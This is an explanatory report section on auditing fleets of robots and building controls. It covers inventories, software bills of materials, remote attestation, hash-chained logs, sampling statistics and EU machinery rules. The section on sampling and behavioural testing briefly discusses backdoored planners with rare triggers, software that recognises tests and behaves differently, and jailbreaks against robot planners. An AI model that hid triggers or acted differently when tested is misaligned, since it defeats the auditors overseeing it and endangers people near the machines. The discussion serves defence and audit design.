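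The assumption that these machines are physically capable is weaker for now. Vacuum cleaners have the widest demonstrated exposure, and they can spy on a home but cannot carry much. Humanoids can do more, but few do real-world work yet. Driverless cars are the more serious case today because they are heavy, fast and already on the roads. Waymo's fleet is large enough to block roads in a city, though no public evidence shows that an outsider could control it.

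Onboard computing matters less for simple attacks than the scenario suggests, and more for complex ones. The French attackers only needed to change a setting, which the refrigerators then applied. An attacker could also use a remote AI model to send robots instructions over the network, but the operator might end the attack by cutting the connection. A robot with a capable model on board could continue offline. Some current robots run vision-language-action models locally, but these models are far from AGI.

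Simple attacks are also easier to coordinate than complex ones. The refrigeration attack shows that people can cause the same harmful action at hundreds of sites overnight. In the port scenario, different machines would have to obtain explosives, travel to separate targets, deal with obstacles and keep to a schedule. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that with hijacked robots. A mass stoppage or one repeated dangerous movement is therefore a more realistic near-term threat than a coordinated attack in which robots carry out different tasks.

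RAND's paper arranges its remedies as a pyramid. The base is safe design, which includes robots that break down gracefully and move to a place where they can wait without causing harm. The middle is physical and digital security, and the top is laws, liability and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. The paper also recommends giving a robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. It acknowledges that such limits conflict with the economic appeal of general-purpose robots, and that inspectors would struggle to enforce bans across so many machines.

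However, they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they believe that existing security practices for machines could mitigate those risks "if properly applied". The Shark case supports the second point. Amazon, whose cloud service Shark uses, already offered an automatic check that flags this kind of excessive permission and rates it critical, yet the permissions remained in place until a researcher published the flaw.

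## Taking inventory: what each machine runs and who can reach it

The UniBLEed flaws affected the Unitree G1 EDU with firmware up to 1.5.2. An operator whose inventory listed only "twelve Unitree robots" could not tell which ones were affected, if any, without switching on each robot and checking its version. For thousands of machines at dozens of sites, that search can take longer than the repair. Gaps in the inventory also limit stop commands, because the fleet backend sends them only to the machines on its register. If the register omitted 2 per cent of a fleet of 10,000, for example, 200 robots would keep working.

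In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn about attackers who probe the small industrial computers that run pumps, motors and other equipment, including some in commercial buildings. They tell owners first to list every such controller and compare its firmware with a known good copy, and then to patch. They add that owners who rely on contractors with remote access may not realise that their systems are exposed. According to Security Magazine, separate guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also asks owners to sort their equipment by how critical it is, so that they know what to protect first.

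### What a usable record holds

Someone who has to update or stop a machine needs much more information than the serial number and purchase date that are enough for an accountant, as this invented record for a warehouse robot suggests.

| Entry | Example | What staff can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware identity | Serial number, model, site, type of gripper | Which machine this is and where it stands |
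| Firmware | Version on each onboard computer, including the safety controller | Whether a published flaw affects it |
| AI model | Version and fingerprint of the model file, plus any model in the cloud | Which robots changed behaviour after an update |
| Settings and calibration | Speed limit, permitted zones, camera and joint offsets | How to set up a replacement |
| Software components | Every library, with its version and supplier | Whether a flaw in another company's code affects it |
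| Network paths | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile SIM card, service port | Which links they can cut |
| Remote access | Maker, installer and cloud provider, with accounts and contacts | Who can change or stop it |

The fingerprint of the AI model is a hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. If anyone changes the file, the hash changes too, even if the version label stays the same. The operator needs an audit, for example by remote attestation, to prove that the robot is running the model whose hash is on file. Neither the hash nor the audit covers a model in the supplier's data centre, which the supplier can replace without touching the robot. The operator depends on a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of every change to that model.

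People tend to leave settings out of an inventory because the machine already stores them, but that copy is no help once the machine fails. Eberstaller's *House of Br1cks* describes a building with hundreds of actuators on KNX, a widely used standard for building automation. More than 75 per cent of the actuators had stopped working. All the vendors consulted considered the devices lost and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000. The programming was still available, so nobody had to work out again what each device was supposed to control.

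A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a piece of software, with their versions and suppliers. Robot owners need one because little of the code in a robot comes from its manufacturer. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the software of a Unitree G1 and found one program that supervises 26 others, as well as an Amazon toolkit for streaming video. If Amazon announced a flaw in that toolkit, a G1 owner without an SBOM would have no reason to think it concerned their robot.

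In an invented example, an operator has 10,000 machines running 40 different software builds, and someone publishes a flaw in a common image-processing library. With a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each build, the operator searches 40 component lists and finds the faulty version in three builds. The inventory shows that 1,700 machines run one of those three. Without SBOMs, the operator has to ask every maker whether its software contains the faulty version, and wait for replies.

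*Protecting OT's Inherent Front-End Vulnerabilities* (Green, 2026) proposes a method for building a software bill of materials (SBOM) for the front ends of building automation systems, with particular attention to their old database software. The method then adds data on which systems are visible from the internet and ranks the risks on a heat map. This second step is needed because an SBOM alone overstates some dangers, since a faulty library may be in a program that never uses the faulty part or on a device that no outsider can reach. An SBOM also goes out of date with the next update, and it doesn't describe how an AI model behaves.

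The list of parties with remote access is often the hardest entry to complete, because some of them have no contract with the owner. For instance, Unitree's discontinued Go1 robot used another company's cloud service for remote connections. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports that intruders obtained the management keys to this service and gained control. Unitree's later models don't use the service, but the record for a Go1 still used in a laboratory needs to list that company.

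### Two buses in a mine

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, has published an unusually clear example of how to fill in the last two rows of the table. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how Ruter examined a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. The team first asked whether the buses' cameras could send pictures out and whether the supplier could affect the bus remotely.

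In the summer of 2025 they took both vehicles into a disused mine, where the rock blocked mobile signals and other interference, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025). They looked for every connection to the outside and traced each one to the equipment it could reach. The cameras had no internet connection. Only the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, and its maker could access the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card.

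Ruter wrote that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable. It did not report that Yutong had ever done so, or claim that anyone could steer the bus from abroad. Newsday points out that the buses also have human drivers. Press accounts were often less careful. Fortune (2025) reported that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", and electrive quotes a German outlet's claim that 850 Yutong buses in Norway could be remotely controlled from China. Ruter tested one Yutong bus and published no fleet number, so the 850 is best read as the number of buses that might have the same link. An inventory should show which of them do, since this depends on each bus's model, age and equipment.

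Yutong told the press that it complies with the law wherever its vehicles operate and that nobody may view their data without the customer's authorisation. This does not contradict Ruter's finding, which was about what the equipment makes possible rather than what the rules allow.

In the test, experts also found flaws in a Chinese software-update platform whose customers include Yutong, and the platform's provider has since addressed them. A complete record for this bus would therefore name the maker, Yutong, along with the update platform and the mobile company behind the SIM card.

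Ruter could act quickly because the bus's systems were loosely integrated and the critical ones had only one route to the outside, which made them easy to cut off. Ruter is developing firewalls that keep control local. It is also introducing a delay on incoming signals so that staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus, though this would also delay urgent repairs. It promised stricter security requirements in future purchases and asked the national authorities for clear rules. Its experts compare today's buses to a car from 2016 and expect the next generation, with more driver assistance and more closely linked systems, to be harder to secure.

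Other operators can copy the procedure at modest cost, because they need to test only one machine of each type if the rest are identical. A fleet of 10,000 machines of six types would need six tests. The results hold only for the software version tested, because a later update could open a connection that was closed before. The tests should also cover products that are not Chinese, because RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that over-the-air functions are prevalent in all kinds of vehicles.

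The VDL buses matter as much as the Yutongs for maintenance. If someone finds a dangerous fault in the VDL software, a mechanic will have to visit every bus, and the operator will need to know where each one is. Ruter dismissed the VDL buses as "not that interesting", which is fair if the worry is remote interference.

### What one humanoid sent to outside servers

In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre ran a similar but less conclusive test on a Unitree G1 robot, recording its outgoing data just before the robot encrypted it. Over ten minutes, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. Each report contained the battery state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the running services, and the processor and memory load. The connections began within seconds of start-up and restored themselves if interrupted. The researchers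 write that the robot neither asked for consent nor notified its user.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, the longer study behind the paper, adds that a second service on the robot manages updates and receives commands. The link therefore carries traffic in both directions, and an inventory should list it as a route for control as well as data.

It is less clear whether the robot also sent sound and pictures. The researchers found microphone, camera and laser-scanner data flowing between programs inside the G1, but concede that their limited inspection could not confirm that any of it left. The amounts reported do not quite fit together either. A 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds comes to about 1.3 megabytes a day:

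288 reports × 4.6 kB ≈ 1,325 kB

But the paper also gives a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection during the capture. At that rate, the robot would send about 39 megabytes every 300 seconds, more than 8,000 times the size of one report. The paper does not explain the difference. The rate may describe a brief burst, or other data may have travelled over the same link.

Unitree replied on 29 September 2025. According to Pandaily, the company said that its robots work offline by default and connect only when the user authorises it. It said connected robots send basic data, such as the serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region. Unitree also promised to improve how it manages permissions. "Health status" could reasonably include battery levels and joint temperatures, so the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. They disagree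 on whether users had really been told and on where the data goes. The researchers say it goes to Chinese infrastructure.

Both sides have something to gain. Mayoral-Vilches's company sells robot security, and the paper demonstrates the company's own AI tool. The dispute was still open a year later. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which relies on reporting by Tech Times, mentions no independent audit of the whole robot that settled it. The article says the researchers alleged regular transmission of audio and video, which is more than they could confirm.

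Owners can run their own checks without waiting for that audit. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review from a Czech university institute, likewise calls the public evidence on the G1 limited and recommends that buyers with sensitive sites do their own testing before they accept a robot. It advises them to record all network traffic from the first start, list every active service, establish what normal traffic looks like, and then allow only approved connections. CIIRC prefers to block unwanted traffic at a separate firewall, because when researchers tried to turn off the reporting programs on the robot itself, its software restarted them. Isolating the robot completely gives more certainty, but the owner loses remote management and over-the-air updates.

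### Exposed building systems

The most quoted figures for buildings come from Claroty (2025), a company that sells protection for industrial and building equipment. It analysed more than 467,000 building management and automation devices in 529 organisations. In 75 per cent of the organisations, at least some devices had a known exploited vulnerability, a flaw that attackers have already used somewhere.

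That percentage counts organisations, and a single flawed device is enough to put an organisation among them. The average organisation in the sample had about 883 devices. If every organisation had exactly that many, and each device had the same independent chance p of such a flaw, then:

1 − (1 − p)⁸⁸³ = 0.75, which gives p ≈ 0.0016

One flawed device in about 640 would be enough to produce the headline figure of 75 per cent. The real share of flawed devices is probably higher, because flaws cluster in products from the same maker, but we can't tell from that figure how much higher.

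Claroty's 51 per cent is harder to interpret because the company describes it in two ways. The figure covers organisations that have devices with flaws linked to ransomware and also connect them insecurely to the internet. In Claroty's blog post, it appears to be a share of all 529 organisations, or about 270. In the press release, it is a share of those already affected, which would be about 202, or 38 per cent of the total. According to the press release, only 2 per cent of the devices in these organisations carry this combined risk. For an organisation of average size, that is about 18 devices, which one technician could deal with once they had been found.

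The sample includes only organisations that Claroty's team analysed, so it cannot represent buildings in general. An organisation with hundreds of networked controllers has many more chances to fail the test than a small office block. McHale estimates that most commercial buildings have no digital systems to examine.

Scans of the internet do not depend on a vendor's choice of organisations, though they find only devices that respond to requests from outside. DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteer security researchers, searched for building systems that use BACnet (*Exposed BACnet Devices*, 2022). A public search engine for connected devices listed 29,736. DIVD's own scan then found 12,572 that were vulnerable, and the group notified the owners. Censys, a company that maps the internet, later counted more than 40,000 exposed control devices in the US alone (*Research Report*). All but 18,000 of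 these used building protocols, so building systems made up over half.

Such totals depend heavily on the method. For early 2026, Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives about 134,000 exposed industrial control hosts of all kinds worldwide, while Trend Micro, using a different search engine in July, gives just over 74,000. In Flare's *427 or 4 Devices?*, one ordinary search of British addresses for Modbus, another control protocol, found 427 results and a second found 4, because the first counted everything that responded to the protocol and the second counted only devices that gave their product name. BACnet counts seem steadier. When SANS Internet Storm Center compared three scanning services, their counts differed widely for the most common protocols except BACnet.

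Even a reliable count of exposed devices does not show who owns them. TrendAI found 6,300 exposed devices within a kilometre of more than 1,000 US data centres, 81 per cent of them on BACnet or the protocol used by Honeywell's Niagara. Some may belong to the data centres and others to neighbouring offices.

Age makes the problem worse. At Black Hat Europe 2025, Gjoko Krstic of Zero Science Lab presented research on one vendor's building management software, which is used in more than 1,000 buildings worldwide. WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site, reports that the software had many flaws and was open to the internet, although the vendor advises customers to put it behind a private network. Krstic found that one flaw came from 18-year-old firmware code. *Project Brainfog* (Black Hat Europe, 2025) traces the product to a controller that American Auto-Matrix launched in 2009.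 The code then passed through several acquisitions without a proper security audit, and some later repairs fixed a symptom but not its cause. A building owner could not have learned this history from the current vendor's name on the cabinet, but might have from an SBOM that named the original supplier.

### How inventories go wrong

The most common gap in an inventory may be equipment that a contractor added for convenience. On 30 July 2026, CISA (2026) warned American water companies that attackers were reaching controllers through mobile modems that operators, vendors or installers had fitted, and that some of these modems were missing from both the documentation and routine scans. Attackers changed passwords to lock operators out, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)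 reports that CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in July, most often controllers wired directly to a mobile modem. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* cautions that attackers did not necessarily break into all of them. A lift or chiller contractor can leave the same kind of modem in an office basement.

Outsiders who spot the device can seldom help. Censys finds that about 70 per cent of exposed control hosts, or some 94,000, are on consumer or mobile networks. The registration data for these addresses often lists the phone company, which has no authority over the equipment and may not know who owns it. Although DIVD could warn the owners it found in 2022, such a warning would never reach many owners of a forgotten modem.

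Buildings are also sold with their controls in place, and the buyer may not receive the passwords or a list of the firms that can still log in. In rented buildings, responsibility is often split between landlord and tenant. WeLiveSecurity notes that the landlord may know less about security than the tenant and be less careful, while the tenant may not realise how much its business depends on the landlord's controls. An intruder who used the heating controls to heat a server room, or the fire system to release the doors, would harm the tenant, who may have no inventory of either system.

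Repairs can make a correct inventory wrong. Suppose a technician replaces a dead field controller with a spare from the van. The spare has a different serial number and firmware two years older, with a flaw that the owner has fixed everywhere else. The inventory now shows the old controller as offline and doesn't list the one running the fan. The owner can catch most such cases by not counting a repair as finished until the new device is in the inventory, and by blocking unlisted devices from the network.

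A fleet with machines from several makers is harder to inventory because each maker's backend shows only its own machines. Ruter's two buses would need two update procedures, one over the air and one in the workshop. Version numbers from different makers are not comparable, and one maker may use "offline" for a robot that is switched off while another uses it for a robot that is working without a connection. The operator therefore needs its own list, with one set of definitions, that draws on the makers' systems without depending on them.

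An operator can estimate how much is missing by comparing two lists from separate sources, a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the purchase records of a group of buildings contain 900 controllers, a network scan finds 800, and 720 are on both lists (invented numbers). The scan has found 720 of the 900 recorded devices, or 80 per cent. If it finds 80 per cent of all devices, the total is:

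N ≈ (900 × 800) / 720 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different controllers, so about 20 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. This estimate assumes that a device missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second, which is false for forgotten equipment. A modem that a contractor installed without paperwork, and that connects only to a mobile network, will be missing from both lists, so the true gap will be larger than 20. Somebody has to go to the site and open the cabinet to find such a modem.

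## Auditing a fleet: logs, proof of software and sampling

An inventory lists the software each machine should be running. An audit must check whether the machine runs that software, whether it behaves as it did when someone approved it, and whether anyone has interfered with it since. A machine can pass one of these checks and fail another. For instance, a robot with a backdoored planner may be running the version its owner approved. In the French refrigerator attack, the intruders changed defrost settings, so a check of firmware versions alone might have found nothing wrong.

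### Proving which software a machine started with

A robot's reported version number is weak evidence, because an intruder who controls the robot can fake it. Remote attestation is a machine's cryptographic proof of which software it loaded at startup. It usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own memory and keys, which the robot's main software cannot rewrite.

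The process begins when the robot powers up. A short piece of code that nobody can change after manufacture calculates a hash of the next program, passes it to the chip and only then runs that program. Each program does the same for the one after it, through the operating system to the control software and the file that holds the AI model. The chip does not let any program write a value of its choice into the register that stores the result. It only combines the current value r with each new hash h:

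r_new = H(r_old ‖ h)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final r depends on every program and on their order. If someone has altered a program, r changes, and a later program cannot restore the expected value because nobody knows a practical way to reverse H.

A server then asks the robot for a report, sending a random number with the request. The chip signs r and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip, so an old report recorded before an intrusion will not pass. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* calls the device that reports (here the robot) the attester, the server that appraises the report the verifier, and the party that acts on the result the relying party. In a fleet, the relying party would normally be the backend, which can refuse to give a robot work until the verifier accepts its report.

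The signature proves only that the value came from a particular chip. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier also needs reference values to compare with that value, and endorsements from parties it trusts. The operator has to add the reference values for a new version before sending it out, or healthy robots will fail the check as soon as they restart. Robots usually send the individual hashes along with r so that the verifier can see which file differs.

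Attestation takes little time on small robots. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check added 314 milliseconds before a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot fitted with a TPM, joined its network. All four staged attacks came over the network and none altered the start-up software, so the experiment did not test whether attestation catches a tampered robot. Large AI models would add to the delay. As an illustration, hashing a 6-gigabyte file at one gigabyte per second takes six seconds.

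### What a genuine version leaves open

Attestation covers only the software loaded at start-up. If an intruder later takes over a program in memory, the measurements do not change, so a robot that runs for weeks without a restart can keep sending acceptable reports. Regular restarts remove malware that exists only in memory, but they also destroy the evidence of it. An operator who suspects an intrusion should copy the memory and logs before restarting the robot.

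The proof also covers only the computers whose software is measured. The Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's G1 EDU could give an intruder control of the computer that moves the robot, and a chip that measures only the planner's computer would not detect a change to the other one. If part of the model runs in the supplier's data centre, the servers there would need their own attestation.

Genuine software can also act on false information. Many robots use ROS 2, an open framework whose security extension checks the identity of the programs on a robot and encrypts their messages. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that this protection begins only once a message enters the system, and does not establish that the data match the robot's physical state. If someone knocks a camera ten degrees out of line, its pictures will still arrive with valid credentials, so the auditor has to check the camera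 against something in the room.

Many building controllers cannot attest to their software. The controller behind the building software that Krstic studied came out in 2009, five years before the current TPM standard. A technician can read such a controller's firmware through a service port and compare it with a known good copy, but this requires a site visit and works only if the controller returns its real firmware. An owner can also place a gateway with its own TPM in front of the old controllers. The gateway can attest to its own software and record the commands that pass through it, but it cannot verify the software on the devices behind it.

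### Keeping a log that nobody can quietly edit

To explain an accident, an auditor needs to know which commands the machine received and who sent them, which model version and settings were in use, when a person or the safety controller overrode the model, what caused each stop, and who logged in remotely. Suppose a robot arm hits a shelf at 14:03. The log shows that a technician from the manufacturer opened a remote session at 13:40, raised the speed limit at 13:52 and disconnected at 13:55 without restoring it. Without the session records, the auditor would see only a fast movement and might blame the model.

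Recording everything is impractical. If a model sets targets for 30 joints 200 times a second, and each target takes 4 bytes, one robot produces:

30 × 4 × 200 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 gigabytes a day

A fleet of 10,000 would produce about 21 terabytes, before any video. It is better to store a small permanent log of events, plus detailed data that the robot continually overwrites unless a collision or emergency stop makes it save the last few minutes. Perlo and colleagues want future standards to require such "black boxes", which would preserve the sensor input and, if possible, the robot's reasoning from before an adverse event. The reasoning is weaker evidence than the sensor input, because a low-level model does not always follow the plan it receives.

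An intruder's first wish may be to delete the entries about the intrusion. The usual way to expose this is a hash chain, in which the hash stored with each entry eᵢ also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

If someone deletes or changes entry 500, the stored hashes no longer match from that point on. An intruder with full control of the robot could recalculate all the hashes, so the robot must regularly send its latest one to a server that neither the robot nor its maker can alter. If it sends one every ten minutes, the intruder can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of the log without causing a mismatch. A missing hash may also indicate tampering, or only that the robot lost its signal, for example in a lift.

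For large logs, engineers arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash covers the two below it. The auditor can then confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by using about 20 hashes, without reading the other entries. The number is about 20 because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

None of this prevents a compromised program from writing a false entry or no entry at all. Auditors can check for both by comparing records from equipment that an intruder would have to compromise separately. A firewall's list of connections should match the robot's list of remote sessions, and the stops recorded by the safety controller should match those recorded in the backend.

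### Logs in homes and workplaces

A log detailed enough to explain an accident may also reveal when a family is at home or which warehouse worker presses the stop button most often. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that black boxes would give intruders another store of data to steal. The exposed camera feeds of the Shark and DJI vacuums show that this risk is real. Perlo and colleagues also question how consent can work in public spaces, where passers-by may not know who controls a robot's recordings or how to opt out.

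Much of the conflict concerns video and sound, which an audit seldom needs in full. Records of commands, model versions and remote sessions contain little information about bystanders, and an operator can keep them for years. The machine can store video in encrypted form and delete it after a few days unless an incident requires keeping it. In a workplace, the company could split the decryption key with the staff's representatives, so that neither side could open a recording alone.

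The operator can erase a log entry's contents for privacy without breaking the hash chain, as long as it keeps the entry's hash. The hash proves that the entry existed and that later entries are intact. However, if the contents were easy to guess, such as one of 40 employees' names, anyone could hash all 40 names and find the match. To prevent this, the robot should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and erase that number together with the contents.

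### How many machines to inspect

Attestation can cover every equipped machine because it is automatic. Inspections that need a person, such as testing an emergency stop or opening a cabinet, usually cover a sample. If a fraction p of a very large fleet is faulty and the auditor picks n machines at random, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who finds no faults can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below p if this chance is at most 5 per cent:

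(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 per cent: n ≥ 298.1, or 299 machines

For p = 0.1 per cent: n ≥ 2,994.2, or 2,995 machines

The number of inspections needed is approximately 3/p. At two hours per machine, 299 inspections would take one inspector about 15 working weeks, and 2,995 would take nearly three years.

The size of the fleet makes little difference. For a fleet of 10,000, the numbers fall only to 294 and 2,588. To have a 95 per cent chance of including a single tampered machine, the auditor would have to inspect 9,500 of the 10,000. The result also depends on finding no faults. An auditor who wants to allow for one faulty machine and still conclude that the fault rate is below 1 per cent has to plan for 473 inspections from the start.

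The formula works only if every machine is equally likely to be picked. Suppose 500 of 10,000 robots have corroded brakes, all at one coastal warehouse. A random sample of 299 would almost certainly include at least one of them, and would include about 15 on average. If the maker instead offers 299 robots from other sites, the sample will contain none, and the audit report will look just as good. The auditor should draw serial numbers at random from the operator's inventory, without the maker's help and shortly before the visit. Even then, the sample cannot include machines missing from the inventory.

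Randomly sampling robots does not help an auditor find a backdoor that every robot carries, because all 299 in the sample pass unless an inspector happens to use the trigger. Testing more situations instead of more robots helps little if the trigger is rare. If it occurs in one situation in a million, an auditor who runs 2,995 random trials has only a 0.3 per cent chance of encountering it, and would need about three million trials for a 95 per cent chance. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by accident.

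Software can change its behaviour when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the cheating. An auditor guarding against deliberate deception has to inspect the model and its training, watch machines at ordinary work, and rely on limits that hold whatever the model does.

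### Testing how the model behaves

Robots with identical software and hardware tend to make the same mistakes, so testers of behaviour sample situations rather than machines. To test a kitchen robot, for example, a tester writes a set of tasks and varies the position of the cups, the lighting, the wording of the instruction and whether somebody's hand is in the way. The robot attempts each version several times. The tester scores success and harm separately, because a robot can deliver the cup and still hit somebody's hand.

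The result depends heavily on which situations the certifier tests. Some models with near-perfect scores on standard tasks fail after small changes to the scene, and the jailbreaks used to test RoboGuard worked against an unguarded planner in most cases. A certifier would therefore have to include unfamiliar rooms and hostile users as well as ordinary tasks.

In 2025, Perlo and colleagues found few established benchmarks for the safety of embodied AI, but many for chatbots and other software. They point to work at Google DeepMind and by the RoboArena team as a start. They want tests of whether a robot resists jailbreaks and intrusions and stays within its stated area of use, how well its software suits its hardware, and how several robots behave together. For vision-language-action models, they propose testing the whole loop from image to movement, to see whether something in the camera's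 view can lead to an unsafe action.

Nobody can test an AI-controlled robot in every situation, as engineers once could with a machine that followed a fixed routine, so evidence of its safety has to be statistical. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much the robots do. If a model causes no harm in 299 randomly chosen situations, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent. But a robot that meets 1,000 such situations a day could still cause nearly ten harmful events daily, and a fleet of 10,000 could cause nearly 100,000. A test of that size can reveal a bad model but is far too small to justify approving one for a fleet. Independent limits on force and speed have to reduce the harm from the failures that remain.

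Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable, but Perlo and colleagues describe a persistent "reality gap": models trained only in simulation often don't act as intended in the physical world. Friction, soft materials, worn joints and delays in the network are all hard to reproduce. The gap varies by task, so a tester has to measure it by running the same situations both ways. Here is an invented result for 200 situations:

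| | Fails on the real robot | Succeeds on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 9 | 3 |
| Succeeds in simulation | 11 | 177 |

The simulation predicted only 9 of the 20 real failures, even though the overall success rates were similar, at 94 per cent in simulation and 90 per cent on the real robot. The real robot failed in 11 (5.9 per cent) of the 188 situations in which the simulated robot succeeded. A million more simulated trials would not reduce that figure, because it comes from errors in the simulation. Simulation is better suited to finding failures that testers then confirm on real hardware than to proving that none remain.

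Building owners can let an optimiser calculate setpoints for several weeks without sending them, while the existing controls run the building, an option robot operators mostly lack. Staff can then look for setpoints that would have broken a limit or left a room cold. This tests the optimiser on real sensor data at no risk, but it cannot show how the building would have responded, and a trial in July does not test how the optimiser handles frost.

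### Who may demand an audit

An operator can write audit rights into a purchase contract. Outsiders need a legal basis, which for machinery in Europe will come mainly from the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, and also applies in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

The Regulation requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and to keep this information easily accessible at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to its configuration. Its control system must log interventions and the versions of safety software installed since the sale, and keep these records for five years after each upload. If the machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, it must also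 record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year.

These duties cover much of what an auditor needs, but they leave gaps. The five-year log and the one-year record are kept only to show that the machine complies when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the duties give an operator or an injured worker no right to see them. The version log covers safety software, and a maker could argue that the model choosing a robot's movements is not safety software. The Regulation also does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that learns on the job, but whether it covers a model that stays fixed between updates is open to dispute. The rules on installed software are also hard to apply to a model that runs in a data centre.

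The Regulation exempts motor vehicles, machinery specially designed for the military or police, and many household appliances, probably including most robot vacuums. A chiller or ventilation unit can count as machinery, but an office building as a whole does not. Because the Regulation governs design and construction, fleets bought before it takes effect will not automatically gain the required logs.

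The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, changed how the AI Act applies to machinery but left these logging duties unchanged. Most of the AI Act's detailed requirements will no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's articles on automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French organisation for preventing occupational risks, says manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. For about 18 months, the general machinery rules will apply without the new AI requirements.

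The change should also settle a complaint by Perlo and colleagues, who called it contradictory that the Machinery Regulation requires certain records to be kept for a year and the AI Act for at least six months. A maker could have met both requirements by keeping all the records for a year. A more serious gap concerns software that optimises how buildings run. According to a recital in the 2026 amendment, AI meant solely to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate a service has no safety function. A supplier that sells its optimiser only to save energy will therefore probably avoid the high-risk rules, even if the software controls the ventilation of a full lecture hall.

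Technical standards describe good practice but do not by themselves let anyone inspect a machine. The standards body ISO has standards for industrial robots (ISO 10218) and service robots (ISO 13482), and said in May 2025 that it would write one for humanoids. Perlo and colleagues find that even recent revisions do not deal with robots capable of advanced reasoning. Standards gain legal force when a contract or law refers to them. For example, until the EU has machinery standards for high-risk AI, authorities will presume that a system that meets the corresponding AI Act standards also complies with the machinery rules on such AI.

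Road vehicles have separate rules. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. These reports reveal harm only after it has happened, and regulators can't calculate a crash rate from them without knowing the miles driven. Perlo and colleagues describe a proposed US programme, AV STEP, that would go further by requiring approved manufacturers to share how they developed their vehicles, where the vehicles are meant to drive and how people oversee them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company legally responsible while a car drives itself, so an investigator at least knows whom to ask for the logs.

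### Can certification keep up?

Perlo and colleagues want governments to require embodied systems to pass safety evaluations before the public can use them. Each system would have a "model card" that describes its training, its safety test results and the settings its maker designed it for. Regulators could enforce this by auditing makers and developers, with stricter tests for a driverless limousine than for a toy. Most of the testers this would require do not exist yet. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories, which now test things like materials and locks, to evaluate such systems, and they suggest a national laboratory or private assessors.

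RAND's Vermeer and colleagues doubt that inspection could enforce bans on dangerous combinations of abilities across so many robots. They add that a malicious maker could ignore a ban and a legitimate one could meet its wording while defeating its purpose. Their doubt does not extend to certification in general, and they too call for testing and evaluation, especially of foreign systems. They also recommend limiting robots to the abilities their jobs require, which would leave inspectors with less to inspect.

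The doubt is most convincing if inspectors have to visit every machine. Certification by software version needs far fewer visits. For 10,000 robots running three versions, an authority would need three sets of behavioural tests, 10,000 automatic attestation reports and about 299 physical inspections. If the fleet doubled, only the number of automatic reports would grow much. This favours Perlo and colleagues' proposal, at least for large fleets of robots that can produce these reports and whose makers cooperate.

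Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle than fleet size. A maker that releases a model every two weeks would submit 26 versions a year, and if each assessment took two months, about four would be awaiting results at any time. Authorities would need a rule for which updates require a new test. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" does not provide one, because it covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. It would exclude a planned update that makes a robot move faster.

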